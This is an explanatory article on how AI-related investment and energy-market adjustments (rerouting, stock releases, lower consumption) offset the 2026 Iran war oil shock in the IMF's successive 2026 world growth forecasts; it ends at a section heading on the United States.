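# How AI investment offset the 2026 Middle East war energy shock in the IMF's growth projections

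## The war, the AI spending boom and how the IMF forecasts growth

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), a lending organization of 191 member countries, publishes some of the most widely used forecasts of the world economy. On 13 October 2026, it projected that world output would grow 3.1 percent in 2026, down from 3.5 percent in 2025. This was slightly higher than its July projection of 3.0 percent, even though war had broken out in the Middle East, the Strait of Hormuz (the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf) had closed, and oil cost more than $100 a barrel. The Reuters report *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) attributes the improvement largely to strong investment in artificial intelligence (AI). AI investment here means spending on data centers, chips and servers, and on the power equipment and software that go with them.

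*IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva told the fund's annual meeting in Bangkok that "two big opposing forces" were at work: a drag from lost energy supplies and a surge from AI-led investment. She added that the IMF's growth projection for 2026, 3.1 percent, was the same as a year earlier, before the war. The two forces did not quite cancel out, however, because the IMF had become more optimistic in the meantime, and just before the war its staff expected 3.4 percent. The offset is the part of the growth lost to the energy shock that AI investment made up.

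The IMF gave two reasons for the world economy's resilience. In a passage of the October report that the economist Michael Roberts reproduces on his blog (Roberts (2026), in *Resilient?*), the IMF's staff put the adjustment of energy markets first and the AI boom second. They estimated that the world economy would have grown 2.5 percent in 2026 without the energy adjustments. This is not an estimate of growth without AI investment.

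### The war and the strait

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The opening strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and many other senior officials and commanders, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz. Wiseman's *IMF expects world economy to grow a sluggish 3% this year* (2026) puts the strait's share at a fifth of the world's crude oil and natural gas. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) puts it at about a quarter of the oil traded by sea, a smaller total that excludes oil countries use at home or move by pipeline.

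In June the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding meant to end the war, but US strikes resumed in early July. On 8 July, the day the IMF published its summer forecast, President Donald Trump declared the ceasefire over. AP's *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still shut* (2026) reports that the strait was still shut at the end of August, when Iran made a non-binding proposal for designated commercial shipping routes through Iranian and Omani waters. In early November the United States carried out strikes in the strait itself, which AP's *US strikes in the Strait of Hormuz create more questions* (2026) covers.

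By late November the talks had stalled. Both sides were still exchanging strikes, though ABC News judged the fighting less intense than in the first weeks. The US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, while Iran claimed to control the Strait of Hormuz and to be attacking ships passing through it. Oil prices were nonetheless falling slowly, according to CBS News' *Iran War Updates*. At the start of December, CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported Iran's claim that mines had hit more tankers despite US military protection. On 6 December, *Iran turns Strait of Hormuz into Washington's biggest dilemma* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, described the American choice as more war or acceptance of seven Iranian conditions. PressTV is not a neutral source, but it agrees with the American outlets that ships still could not pass freely. The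 IMF's October forecast assumes that the strait reopens in March 2027 and that conditions come close to prewar levels by the following October.

### The scale of AI investment

The IMF has said that AI investment could exceed $2 trillion in 2026, a Chinese business daily reported (陈 2026, *IMF：AI投资今年或超2万亿美元*). That is a little under 2 percent of annual world output, which is somewhat over $120 trillion at market prices. For 2025, the best indicator is US investment in information technology, which reached its highest share of output since 2001, the end of the dot-com boom (Adrian and Gourinchas, January 2026, *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom*). Georgieva said in a speech in Singapore that she expects the AI buildout to exceed earlier spending on railroads, electricity grids and telecommunications, relative to the size of the economy (Kurtenbach 2026, *IMF chief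 urges countries to do more to curb debt*).

AI hardware and related technology products make up more than a tenth of world trade in goods, according to an October speech by Georgieva that a Chinese financial newspaper summarized (中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026)). The United States and China account for 57 percent of the data centers built since 2024, according to IMF figures in the same article.

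AI investment's direct contribution to growth depends on how much more companies spend this year than last, so none of these numbers measures it. In a hypothetical example, if AI investment rose from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion in a $120 trillion world economy, the increase would add about 0.4 percentage points to world growth, less any part that came from higher chip prices rather than more chips. If companies spent $2 trillion again the following year, the direct contribution would be zero.

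### How the IMF arrives at a world growth rate

The IMF publishes its forecasts in the *World Economic Outlook* (WEO), which it releases in full each April and October and updates each January and July. It builds the world forecast from forecasts for individual countries. The IMF says its staff gather information mainly through its five regional departments, in regular consultations with member governments. More than 190 country teams make the projections for their own countries, according to the foreword to the *World Economic Outlook* (2025). The Research Department coordinates the teams, which work from common assumptions, such as the same oil price, so that their forecasts are consistent with each other.

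The front matter of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) lists the main assumptions behind the October 2026 forecast: oil averages $95.74 a barrel in 2026 and $87.39 in 2027, governments keep to their established policies, and inflation-adjusted exchange rates stay at their August 2026 average. The 2026 oil price is about 41 percent above the 2025 average. It is lower than the prices of over $100 in the news partly because the yearly average includes January and February, before the war.

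The resulting central forecast is called the baseline. It projects growth if the strait reopens in March and the other assumptions hold, so the more doubtful those assumptions are, the less reliable the forecast is. In April the IMF's staff were so unsure about the war that they published a "reference forecast" instead of the usual baseline, along with scenarios of a longer or wider war (executive summary, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*, April 2026).

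A forecast built from country projections has no separate line for AI. The Korean team's view of chip demand goes into Korean exports, the American team's view of data centers goes into American investment, and the 3.1 percent growth forecast includes both. Measuring AI's contribution requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what growth would have been if only AI were absent.

The IMF then combines its country forecasts into a global one, which requires deciding how much weight to give each country. One method is to convert every country's gross domestic product (GDP) into dollars at market exchange rates. But a haircut or a month's rent costs far less in India than in the United States, so market rates understate how much India produces. For its headline figure, the IMF uses purchasing-power weights, which value output at comparable prices everywhere. By that measure, India makes up roughly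 8 percent of the world economy and the United States 15 percent, compared with about 3.5 and 26 percent at market exchange rates.

The choice of weights changes which country appears to contribute more to world growth. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) summarizes the October projections, which put 2026 growth at 7 percent in India and 2.3 percent in the United States. Multiplying these rates by purchasing-power weights gives a contribution to world growth of nearly 0.6 percentage point from India and about 0.35 from the United States. With market-exchange-rate weights, India contributes about 0.25 point and the United States about 0.6. Since poorer countries tend to grow faster, world growth is usually lower when measured at market rates, by about half a percentage point in recent years. The IMF publishes the market-rate figure in a separate table.

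The choice of weights matters for the offset because so much AI investment happens in the United States. One extra percentage point of American growth adds about 0.15 point to the IMF's headline rate and 0.26 point to world growth at market exchange rates. An estimate of AI's contribution that uses one set of weights therefore cannot be subtracted directly from a growth rate that uses the other.

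The world average can also hold steady while the forecasts for most economies change. The number of economies that account for 95 percent of world growth fell from 54 in the April forecast to 32 in the October forecast. Xinhua reported that the IMF lowered its forecasts for roughly 47 percent of economies when it raised its forecast for the world.

### How dearer oil lowers growth and investment raises it

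Suppose a country spends 3 percent of its GDP on imported oil and gas, and the price rises by 41 percent. In the short run people still have to drive and heat their homes, so the quantity hardly changes. The country now pays foreigners an extra 1.2 percent of its GDP for the same fuel. Its terms of trade have worsened, meaning that the price of its exports has fallen relative to the price of its imports.

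The higher import bill makes the country poorer, but it does not directly reduce real GDP, which measures the volume of production and is the basis for every growth rate in the WEO. Production falls afterward, as households that pay more for fuel spend less on everything else, and firms facing higher costs for transport, power and materials cut output or raise prices. If the price rises spread, the central bank keeps interest rates higher than it otherwise would, and people borrow less to build houses or buy machinery. In its April summary, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) identified commodity prices, inflation expectations and tighter financial conditions as the ways the war would reach the world economy. By October the IMF expected world inflation of 4.7 percent for 2026, up from 4.1 percent in 2025. Poorer importers' currencies often weaken too, which makes oil priced in dollars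 even more expensive for them. The terms of trade improve for energy exporters outside the war zone, and Nukta, summarizing the IMF's July update, counted them among the gainers.

Investment enters GDP more directly. National accountants compute GDP as

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

and the last term is the one that causes trouble with data centers. Suppose a company spends $100 on one. Of that, $60 goes on chips from abroad and $40 on local construction and electrical work. Investment rises by $100 and imports rise by $60, so GDP at home rises by $40. In the country that makes the chips, exports rise by $60 and so does GDP. The world as a whole gains the full $100. The share that goes on foreign goods, here 60 percent, is the import content of the investment.

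Real supply chains split the money among more countries. If the chipmaker had to buy $15 of parts and materials from a third country, its own country would keep $45 and the third would get $15. All of it still counts toward world GDP, so an investment boom can add modestly to the GDP of the country that pays for it and still add a great deal to the world total. The import content of AI investment is evidently high. The United States and China accounted for more than three-quarters of the world's net imports of AI hardware in 2025, so a good part of what companies spend in those two countries adds to growth elsewhere.

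AI investment can therefore raise a country's growth through four channels. The first is domestic investment, the $40 in the example. The second is hardware exports, the $60. Georgieva put the boost from the boom at 0.5 to 1 point of growth in Asia's richer economies and 0.2 to 0.8 point in its emerging ones, according to the Austrian news agency (APA's *IWF-Chefin* (2026)). The third is export prices. When buyers compete for scarce chips, the seller's terms of trade improve, and the extra income can pay for more expensive oil even if the factories ship no more chips than before. The fourth is household wealth. Investors who expect profits from AI bid up share prices, and people who own shares feel richer and spend more. In July, Wiseman listed the strong stock market among the things lifting the American economy, and in August The Straits Times' *IMF's Georgieva says global economy weathering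 energy shock, sees fiscal concerns* (2026) reported that AI investment was supporting consumer spending as well as company earnings. This channel is the hardest of the four to measure because nobody records which purchases shareholders would have skipped if share prices had stayed flat.

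## Four IMF forecasts in 2026 and what changed between them

The IMF published four world forecasts between January and October 2026. Its growth projection for the year stayed between 3.0 and 3.3 percent, but the assumptions behind it changed much more. In the January *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026), staff assumed oil at $62 a barrel and treated an escalation in the Middle East as one of several risks. By October, they assumed a price 54 percent higher and had twice pushed back the date by which they expected conditions in the Gulf to return to normal.

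| Forecast | Growth 2026 (%) | Growth 2027 (%) | Inflation 2026 (%) | Oil price 2026 ($ a barrel) | Hormuz reopens | Conditions back to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 62.13 | Not closed | – |
| April | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 82.22 | After a few more weeks of war | Mid-2026 |
| July | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 89.27 | From mid-July 2026 | March 2027 |
| October | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 95.74 | March 2027 | October 2027 |

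The oil price in the table is an average of three crudes (Brent, Dubai and West Texas Intermediate). IMF staff take it from futures markets, where traders agree now on a price for later delivery, and fix it some weeks before they publish. During a war, prices can change a lot in that time. April's central forecast used prices from 10 March and was already out of date when it was published. By the end of March, the market had moved so far that staff based their adverse scenario on the newer prices, as they explained in the foreword to the IMF's April report.

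In July the assumed oil price was, for a while, too high rather than too low. The IMF's July *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) used a price of $89, fixed on 10 June, but also cites a futures curve that implied only $78 for the year. The futures estimate presumably came later, after the June memorandum between the United States and Iran had calmed the market. Then the ceasefire collapsed, and the strait stayed shut through the month in which IMF staff had expected it to start reopening.

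The IMF raised its growth forecast for 2027 as it cut the one for 2026. Staff called this a "V-shaped recovery" at their July briefing (*Press Briefing Transcript*, 2026). Most of this pattern comes from the Gulf. Between April and July, the IMF cut 2026 growth in the Middle East and Central Asia by 1.2 percentage points and raised 2027 growth by 1.9. The region makes up 7 or 8 percent of the world economy, so these revisions alone change world growth by about −0.1 point in 2026 and +0.14 in 2027. The IMF's revisions for the whole world were −0.1 and +0.2. The cut in the 2026 world forecast from 3.1 to 3.0 percent therefore mostly reflects a longer closure of the strait and provides little evidence about AI in either direction.

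### The preconflict forecast

January's 3.3 percent forecast is a poor baseline for measuring the war's effect on growth, because the IMF's country teams had already prepared new projections when the war began. These used commodity prices from 11 February and added up to world growth of 3.4 percent in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2027. IMF staff published them for comparison in the first chapter of the April report, *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026).

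The world economy grew faster at the end of 2025 than IMF staff had expected, at an annualized rate of 3.9 percent in the fourth quarter. Annual growth compares one year's average output with the previous year's, so an economy that ends December at a high level starts January with part of its growth already achieved. Economists call this carryover. The average US tariff rate used in the IMF's projections also fell, from 18.5 percent in January to 13.5 percent in April. The war wiped out an upgrade to the growth forecast, so the 0.2 point drop from January's 3.3 percent to April's 3.1 percent understates its effect.

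The April forecast was 0.3 point below the preconflict forecast in rounded figures, although IMF staff put the near-term downgrade at 0.2 point. Their figures for the two main country groups, 0.2 point for advanced economies and 0.3 for emerging and developing ones, suggest that the true gap was about a quarter of a point. Figures rounded to one decimal place can barely capture differences this small.

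The October forecast for 2026 growth is also 0.3 percentage point below the preconflict forecast. For 2026 and 2027 together, it is only 0.1 point below, because IMF staff expect much of the lost output to return in 2027. That rebound depends on ships passing through the strait again from March.

The preconflict forecast already included all the AI investment that the country teams expected in February. The shortfall of 0.3 point is the net effect of the energy shock, any AI investment beyond those expectations, and everything else that changed in the following eight months. The expected AI spending raises world growth, but only the unexpected part can explain why the shortfall is so small.

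### The adverse and severe scenarios

In April, IMF staff presented two scenarios for a longer war alongside their reference forecast. They produced the scenarios by feeding shocks into a model rather than collecting projections from country teams, and they measured each shock against the January forecast.

In the adverse scenario, oil costs 80 percent more from the second quarter of 2026 than in January's forecast. The price stays near $62 in the first quarter and is about $112 in the other three, so it averages about $100 for the year. It then falls to about $75 in 2027. In the severe scenario, the price doubles to roughly $125 and stays there through 2027, but the cheap first quarter keeps the 2026 average to about $110. Natural gas prices in Europe and Asia rise by 160 percent in the adverse scenario and 200 percent in the severe one, and food prices rise in both.

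Staff then added two shocks that have no fixed relation to the oil price. One was to inflation expectations. People who expect prices to rise faster ask for higher wages and charge more themselves, which adds to inflation. In the adverse scenario, expected inflation for the year ahead rises by up to 0.5 percentage point in advanced economies and 0.9 point in emerging markets other than China, where staff left expectations unchanged because inflation was already very low. In the severe scenario, the increases are 1.0 and 1.3 points.

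The other shock is to credit, as nervous investors demand more interest from risky borrowers. The adverse scenario raises companies' borrowing costs by 0.5 percentage point in advanced economies and China, and by 1 point in other emerging markets, whose governments also pay 0.5 point more. These increases fade in 2027. The severe scenario doubles them and keeps them in place through both 2026 and 2027. In both scenarios, central banks put more weight than usual on holding down inflation and less on protecting output.

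The adverse scenario lowers 2026 growth by 0.8 point to 2.5 percent and raises inflation to 5.4 percent. The severe scenario lowers 2026 growth by 1.3 points to about 2 percent, followed by 2.2 percent growth in 2027 with inflation above 6 percent. The IMF treats world growth below 2 percent as a global recession, which has happened only four times since 1980. Staff put the chance of a global recession in 2026 at 25 percent. In both scenarios, emerging markets other than China lose about twice as much growth as advanced economies.

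Higher energy prices cause a little over half of the loss of growth in 2026 in the adverse scenario. In the severe scenario, they cause 0.6 percentage point of the 1.3-point loss, and the other 0.7 comes from expectations and credit, including the response of central banks. An oil price near $100 is therefore not enough to reduce growth to 2.5 percent without the expectations and credit shocks.

None of these scenarios includes a shock to AI investment. The adverse scenario's 2.5 percent growth happens to equal the IMF's October estimate of growth without the adjustments in energy markets. Silvana Tenreyro, the IMF's new chief economist, repeated that estimate at the October press conference, according to the Thai news site ThaiPublica's *IMF ชี้เศรษฐกิจโลกฟื้นตัวแกร่ง* (2026). For the adverse scenario, staff added three kinds of shock to a prewar forecast, whereas for the October estimate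 they started from the October baseline and removed adjustments such as rerouted supplies and the use of oil stocks.

### How the IMF's account of AI changed

In January, the IMF was already crediting AI investment with supporting growth, but against the effects of tariffs. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, told reporters that "tailwinds from the AI and tech investment boom" had offset the trade disruptions of 2025, according to the Inquirer's *IMF lifts 2026 global growth forecast but flags AI, trade risks* (2026). Staff listed technology investment first, but also credited government budgets, low interest rates, easy financial conditions and the adaptability of private firms.

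In April, AI investment moved down the IMF's list of reasons for the world economy's resilience. In the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Press Briefing* (2026), Gourinchas listed a tech boom last among the things that had helped the world economy through 2025, after lower tariffs than announced, fiscal support and favorable financial conditions. When IMF staff explained in the April chapter why the war had lowered the forecast so little, they cited lower tariffs, existing policy support and carryover, but not AI.

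AI did appear in a separate box in that chapter, where the IMF economist Chris Jackson examined why the world economy grew 3.4 percent in 2025 when staff had forecast 2.8 percent that April. He used the IMF's Global Integrated Monetary and Fiscal (GIMF) model to simulate the effect of one shock at a time. Developments after the April forecast added about 0.6 percentage point to world growth. A quarter of that came from tariffs that did less harm than expected, and the rest came from financial conditions, fiscal policy and AI investment combined.

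July's update, "Global Economy in Crosscurrents of War and Technology," described two major forces, a negative supply shock from the war and a positive technology shock that was "partly" offsetting it. Fiscal support, which had ranked alongside AI in April, was now only a contributing factor.

First-quarter results explain much of the change. World output grew at an annualized rate of 3.0 percent, above the 2.7 percent that IMF staff had projected in April. Staff attributed the stronger growth to more renewable energy, lower energy use per unit of output, fiscal support and strong domestic demand in some countries. But only the four largest net exporters of AI hardware (Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand and Malaysia) beat their forecasts as a group, by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell short by an average of 0.3 percentage point.

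The four exporters added less to the world total than that contrast suggests, because they make up only about 4 percent of the world economy at purchasing-power weights. If both averages were weighted by size, they would imply that world growth missed the April forecast by about 0.1 point, but it beat the forecast by 0.3. The averages evidently give small countries too much weight for this purpose, and larger economies outside the four must also have done better than expected. China did, thanks to high-tech manufacturing and exports but also to public infrastructure spending that the government had brought forward. The United States, one of the two biggest buyers of AI hardware, grew more slowly than forecast because a surge in imports and softer consumer spending offset strong business investment.

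In July, IMF staff assumed that the technology cycle would moderate and that there would be "no exogenous boost to productivity growth". The forecast therefore includes the demand for chips, buildings and power equipment created by companies' AI spending, but adds nothing for efficiency gains from using AI. In April, staff had estimated that faster AI adoption could add up to 0.3 percentage point to world growth in the near term, but they treated this as an upside risk and left it out of the forecast.

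The IMF had already assumed a slowdown before July. In January staff expected momentum in high-tech sectors to ease, and in April they expected AI-driven activity to moderate. The October forecast also has AI demand cooling, ABC News reported. When a boom repeatedly exceeds expectations like these, forecasters have to raise their figures for the countries it benefits, even if their view of its future has not changed. Some of the apparent growth in the IMF's confidence in AI between January and October therefore came from the expected slowdown not having arrived yet.

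In late August Georgieva described a "tug of war" between the energy shock and AI investment, The Straits Times reported. Tenreyro, who had joined the IMF that month, cited the same two forces in October but pointed out that both push prices up, because the war restricts supply and AI adds to demand, ThaiPublica reported. As a result, the growth forecast for 2026 returned to its April level but the inflation forecast did not, as the table shows. The inflation forecast for 2027 rose in every round, from 3.4 percent in January to 4.1 percent in October.

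In October, the IMF also first formally cited AI as an explanation for resilience, ranking it second to the adjustment of energy markets. News agencies disagreed about why the growth forecast rose. Lawder credited AI investment, especially for suppliers of AI hardware such as South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026) credited advanced economies' resilience to high energy prices.

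The two explanations largely describe the same countries. Between July and October the IMF raised its 2026 growth forecast for advanced economies from 1.7 to 2.1 percent and lowered its forecast for emerging and developing economies from 3.8 to 3.7 percent. With purchasing-power weights of about 40 and 60 percent, these changes raise the world forecast by 0.1 point, which matches the published revision. The US forecast stayed at 2.3 percent. Forecasts for the euro area, Japan and Britain rose by between 0.1 and 0.3 point, too little to raise the forecast for all advanced economies by 0.4. Most of the increase must therefore have come from the smaller advanced economies, which include South Korea and Taiwan.

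## How energy markets absorbed most of the oil shock

Growth also held up in 2026 because oil producers, traders, governments and consumers found ways around much of the lost supply. IMF staff estimated in October that closing the strait would have cut world growth this year by 0.9 percentage point without these adjustments, and that the adjustments reduced the loss to about 0.3 point, Xinhua reported. Without them, the IMF put growth at 2.5 percent, compared with 3.1 percent in its baseline.

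These estimates also imply that growth would be about 3.4 percent with the strait open, the same as in the preconflict forecast. They all include the AI investment in the baseline.

According to ThaiPublica, Tenreyro listed rerouted supplies, higher output in other countries, the use of stockpiles, a switch to other energy sources (including renewables) and more efficient energy use. Xinhua's list includes the lower oil intensity of the world economy, meaning that each unit of GDP takes less oil to produce. That decline is largely a trend of several decades, so the 0.6 point probably combines responses to the war with a reduced need for oil that predated it.

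### The oil balance from March to May

Before the war, about 20 million barrels of crude oil and refined products passed through the Strait of Hormuz each day. In the IMF's *The Oil Market Absorbed the War Shock, but Buffers Are Running Low*, Jean-Marc Natal and Azim Sadikov calculated that more than 1.1 billion barrels of crude had failed to reach the market by the end of May. This shortfall equals about ten days of world consumption and is larger than at the same stage of the 1973 oil shock, the Iran-Iraq war or the Gulf War.

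The IMF's July update compares average production and consumption in March to May with the averages for January and February to show how the world made up for the missing oil.

| | Million barrels a day | Running balance |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus in January–February | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Change in Gulf production | −13.8 | −11.8 |
| Change in production elsewhere | +1.8 | −10.0 |
| Lower consumption | +6.0 | −4.0 |
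| Left for stocks to cover | +4.0 | 0 |

The entries add up to a shortfall of 4.0 million barrels a day (2.0 − 13.8 + 1.8 + 6.0 = −4.0). IMF staff divided this shortfall among oil on tankers at sea, stocks in the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), stocks elsewhere and a statistical discrepancy. The four amounts, from smallest to largest, are 0.2, 0.3, 1.1 and 2.4. Lower consumption covered about 43 percent of the 13.8 million barrels lost each day, stocks 29 percent, the earlier surplus 14 percent and extra production outside the Gulf 13 percent.

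The war may have lowered consumption by less than 6 million barrels a day, because the IMF's comparison includes normal seasonal changes, such as northern countries burning less heating fuel in spring. The International Energy Agency (IEA) compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, and by that measure consumption fell by 5 million barrels a day in the second quarter, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026).

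The adjustments protected growth mainly by holding down the price. The world used about 105 million barrels a day in 2025, according to IEA figures reported in *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩* (崔, 2026). If exporters had found no other routes, producers elsewhere had pumped no more and nobody had drawn on stocks, consumption would have had to fall by 18 million barrels a day (the 20 million that normally used the strait, less the surplus of 2 million), or about 17 percent. It fell by a little under 6 percent. Because fuel use responds weakly to price over a few months, a 17 percent cut would have required a far higher price than anyone paid. Crude instead settled at $90 to $100 a barrel soon after the first spike.

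### How each adjustment worked

Saudi Arabia sent crude by pipeline to Yanbu, a port on the Red Sea, and the United Arab Emirates ran Fujairah, its port outside the strait, close to capacity. The July balance doesn't list rerouting separately because its effect is already included in the Gulf loss, which would otherwise be larger. Normally 20 million barrels a day passed through the strait, but Gulf production fell by only 13.8 million, so roughly 6 million must have left the region by some route or gone into storage there. Some of it was Iran's own oil, since IMF staff raised their forecast for Iran in July partly because its exports in March and April had held up better than they expected.

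Producers outside the Gulf pumped nearly 2 million barrels a day more than in 2025, a larger increase than the IMF had expected. The United States added the most, and Venezuela, Guyana and Russia also raised production. Even so, this increase absorbed less of the shock than any other factor, presumably because new wells take months to drill.

Owners of stored oil could start selling it within days. The world had about 8 billion barrels in storage when the war began, a five-year high, according to the IMF's April feature on commodity markets. The IEA announced record emergency releases in March, and companies also sold from their own stocks, notably in China. A company has good reason to sell when oil for later delivery is cheaper than oil today. At the average prices in the IMF's baseline, it could sell a barrel for about $96 in 2026 and replace it for about $87 in 2027. It would lose money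 if the price kept rising, so selling makes sense only if the company expects the shortage to be temporary. In July, IMF staff said the ceasefires and the June memorandum had lowered prices partly by giving owners a reason to run down their stocks.

Lower consumption did the most to close the gap, but it is the hardest adjustment to interpret because the 6 million barrels a day include both fuel switching and lost production. A power station that burns coal instead of oil generates as much electricity, and GDP hardly suffers. Natal and Sadikov found that demand fell most in Asia, where buyers turned to coal and renewables, and The National (2026) reported that Georgieva spoke in August of "some reversal back to coal". A factory that closes for lack of fuel also uses less oil, but that reduction is part of the economic damage. In July, IMF staff assumed that some poorer countries without stocks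 would run short because richer ones would outbid them for cargoes. Drivers cut back less than other users, in part because governments capped fuel prices, paid subsidies or refunded taxes, at a cost to their budgets.

Renewable power mostly replaces coal and gas, because oil generates little of the world's electricity. This frees gas for other buyers but does little for a country short of diesel. Electric cars replace oil directly, and the IEA partly attributes the slow recovery in road fuel demand to electrification and more efficient vehicles.

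The world had reduced its dependence on oil well before the war. A dollar of output takes roughly half as much energy as in 1980, and oil's share of that energy has fallen from about half in 1973 to less than a third, according to the IMF's *Energy efficiency and fuel diversification help cushion the oil shock* (2026). Together, these figures imply that a dollar of output needs about a third as much oil as it did in the 1970s. Gourinchas made the same comparison in April and called the change "a source of resilience", according to Al-Monitor's *IMF cuts 2026 global growth forecast* (2026).

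By a rough calculation, the world's oil cost $2.6 trillion in 2025, a little over 2 percent of GDP, at an average price of about $68 a barrel. At the IMF's assumed price for 2026, it costs about $3.6 trillion, or 3 percent. The increase is about 0.8 percent of world GDP. If the world used three times as much oil per dollar of output, the same price rise would cost about 2.4 percent. Most of the extra money goes from importers to exporters, so it stays within the world economy.

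Oil use per unit of GDP is also falling unusually fast, by about 5.5 percent this year. That estimate combines the IEA's forecast that consumption will drop by 2.7 million barrels a day in 2026, to 102.3 million, with the IMF's forecast that output will grow 3.1 percent. People do not replace cars and boilers fast enough to explain a drop that large, so fuel switching, shortages and going without must account for much of it.

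### Why prices rose more in Asia

By July, the price of liquefied natural gas had risen about 50 percent in Asia and 25 percent in Europe since the start of the war. The US benchmark price, Henry Hub, had risen only about 10 percent.

The differences come largely from how gas is transported. Almost any port with storage tanks can take a cargo of crude, so oil prices worldwide stay fairly close together. Gas shipped across an ocean has to be cooled into a liquid at a plant, carried on a special ship and warmed back into gas at a terminal. Asian buyers took most of the gas that left the Gulf by sea before the war, so they had the most to replace. They bid for cargoes that might otherwise have gone to Europe, and this raised European prices too, although Europe also receives gas by pipeline from Norway and elsewhere. American producers can export only as much as their liquefaction plants can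 handle. Once those plants are full, a higher price in Tokyo cannot increase American exports, and American households and factories keep their cheap supply.

Countries pay different prices for crude oil, and IMF staff cite the type of crude, the distance from the seller, long-term deals between governments, and sanctions as reasons. Taxes and subsidies then affect what drivers pay. For example, if crude made up half the price of gasoline and a fixed tax the other half, a 30 percent rise in crude would raise the pump price by only 15 percent. Actual retail gasoline prices had risen 30 percent in emerging Asia by July, but only 15 percent in Latin America.

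### Which adjustments can run out

Stored oil runs out, whereas a pipeline to the Red Sea or an American oil well can keep delivering the same amount each day. At the March-to-May rate of 4 million barrels a day, the 400 million barrels that IEA members committed would last 100 days. By 21 July they had released 290 million, S&P Global reported. The United States, responsible for 40 percent of the total, had run its reserve down to a 40-year low, close to the minimum that experts say the storage caverns and pipelines need to keep working.

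Most of the world's stored oil can't be spared, because pipelines have to stay full and refineries need crude on hand. The system starts to fail long before the tanks are empty, at a level Natal and Sadikov call the operational minimum. In June, the IMF expected world stocks to fall from 8 billion barrels to about 7.5 billion by July, according to The National's *Global oil inventories will slump to five year low IMF says* (2026). This decline of only 6 percent would take stocks from a five-year high to a five-year low.

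Oil prices could jump before usable stocks run out. IMF staff warned in July that owners of stored oil might stop selling if they saw the shock as permanent, and that countries rushing to rebuild their own stocks could push prices up further. Lower consumption or higher production would have to make up for any oil held back, and both respond slowly.

In October the IMF warned that oil stocks were falling toward "stress levels" at which prices could rise sharply, Xinhua reported. Tenreyro named stocks and efficiency gains as the adjustments approaching their limits. By then the US oil reserve had fallen to its lowest level since 1982, according to *IMF Warns Global Economy Nears Breaking Point As Oil Reserves Shrink* (Pandey, 2026), and the IEA had promised to speed up emergency releases.

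The other adjustments also have limits. Fujairah had little room for more oil by July, and cargoes from Yanbu to Asia normally sail past Yemen, whose Houthi movement has been attacking Saudi Arabia. Producers outside the Gulf can keep up their higher output, but they have already used much of their spare capacity. Natal and Sadikov also warned that some Gulf wells may never fully recover from a long shutdown, particularly if their owners cannot raise the money to restart them.

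### Oil since the October forecast

The market has eased since the IMF's warning. World oil supply rose by 5.3 million barrels a day between August and October, to 105.4 million, and exceeded demand for the first time since the war began. Stocks grew by 52 million barrels in October, but all of the increase was in oil at sea, and stocks on land continued to fall. Much of the new oil was probably still on its way to buyers.

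World oil stocks were 462 million barrels lower at the end of October than when the war began. Before October's rise, the loss must have been about 514 million. Stocks fell by 4 million barrels a day in the first three months of the war, or about 370 million in total. If the IMF and IEA figures cover the same stocks, that leaves about 145 million for June to September, or 1.2 million a day. The decline would then have slowed a good deal by the time the IMF issued its October forecast, although far less oil was left to draw on.

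Gulf exports recovered without a formal reopening of the strait. Tankers whose owners accept the risk cross at night with location systems and mobile phones switched off, according to an Associated Press account in Ship & Bunker's *Investors Break Oil Gains Pattern As Glut Signs Persist* (2026). They transfer the oil to other tankers waiting in the Gulf of Oman, which take it to Asia. Together with the pipelines, these trips kept Gulf exports above 80 percent of prewar levels in November, though slightly below October's level. The IMF's assumption that the strait reopens in March 2027 is therefore a poor guide to current Gulf exports.

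For 2027, the IEA expects supply of 108.1 million barrels a day and demand of about 104.3 million. That surplus of 3.8 million barrels a day would replace the 462 million barrels in about four months. The forecast depends on the Gulf's recovery continuing.

Diesel remains scarce even though crude is easier to buy. Before the war the Gulf produced about a tenth of the world's diesel and jet fuel, and its refineries have not recovered as quickly as its crude exports. Attacks on Russian energy facilities have worsened the shortage. The IEA is counting on faster releases of emergency diesel stocks to cover the gap until refineries produce more. In early October Trump agreed with Russian president Vladimir Putin to temporarily lift US sanctions on imports of Russian diesel, but analysts doubted that this would lower pump prices much.

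In the first days of December, Iran's Revolutionary Guards reported that five tankers had hit mines in the strait. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, rose more than $4 in one day and stood at $95.50 on 2 December (Pan, 2026, *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount*). By the morning of 4 December, it had fallen back to $93 (AsiaOne, 2026, *Oil inches up after more than 2% drop*). US crude stocks had grown by 3.3 million barrels in a week, about nine times as much as analysts expected (Ship & Bunker, 2026, *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact*). Oil still cost about 30 percent more than before the war, the same premium that Georgieva gave in mid-June (2026, *Global Economy Endures War Shock*). Analysts at the bank ING thought the attacks would keep prices somewhat higher but were unlikely to raise them much, because oil was still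 leaving the Gulf.

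## The United States: heavy AI investment, heavy imports

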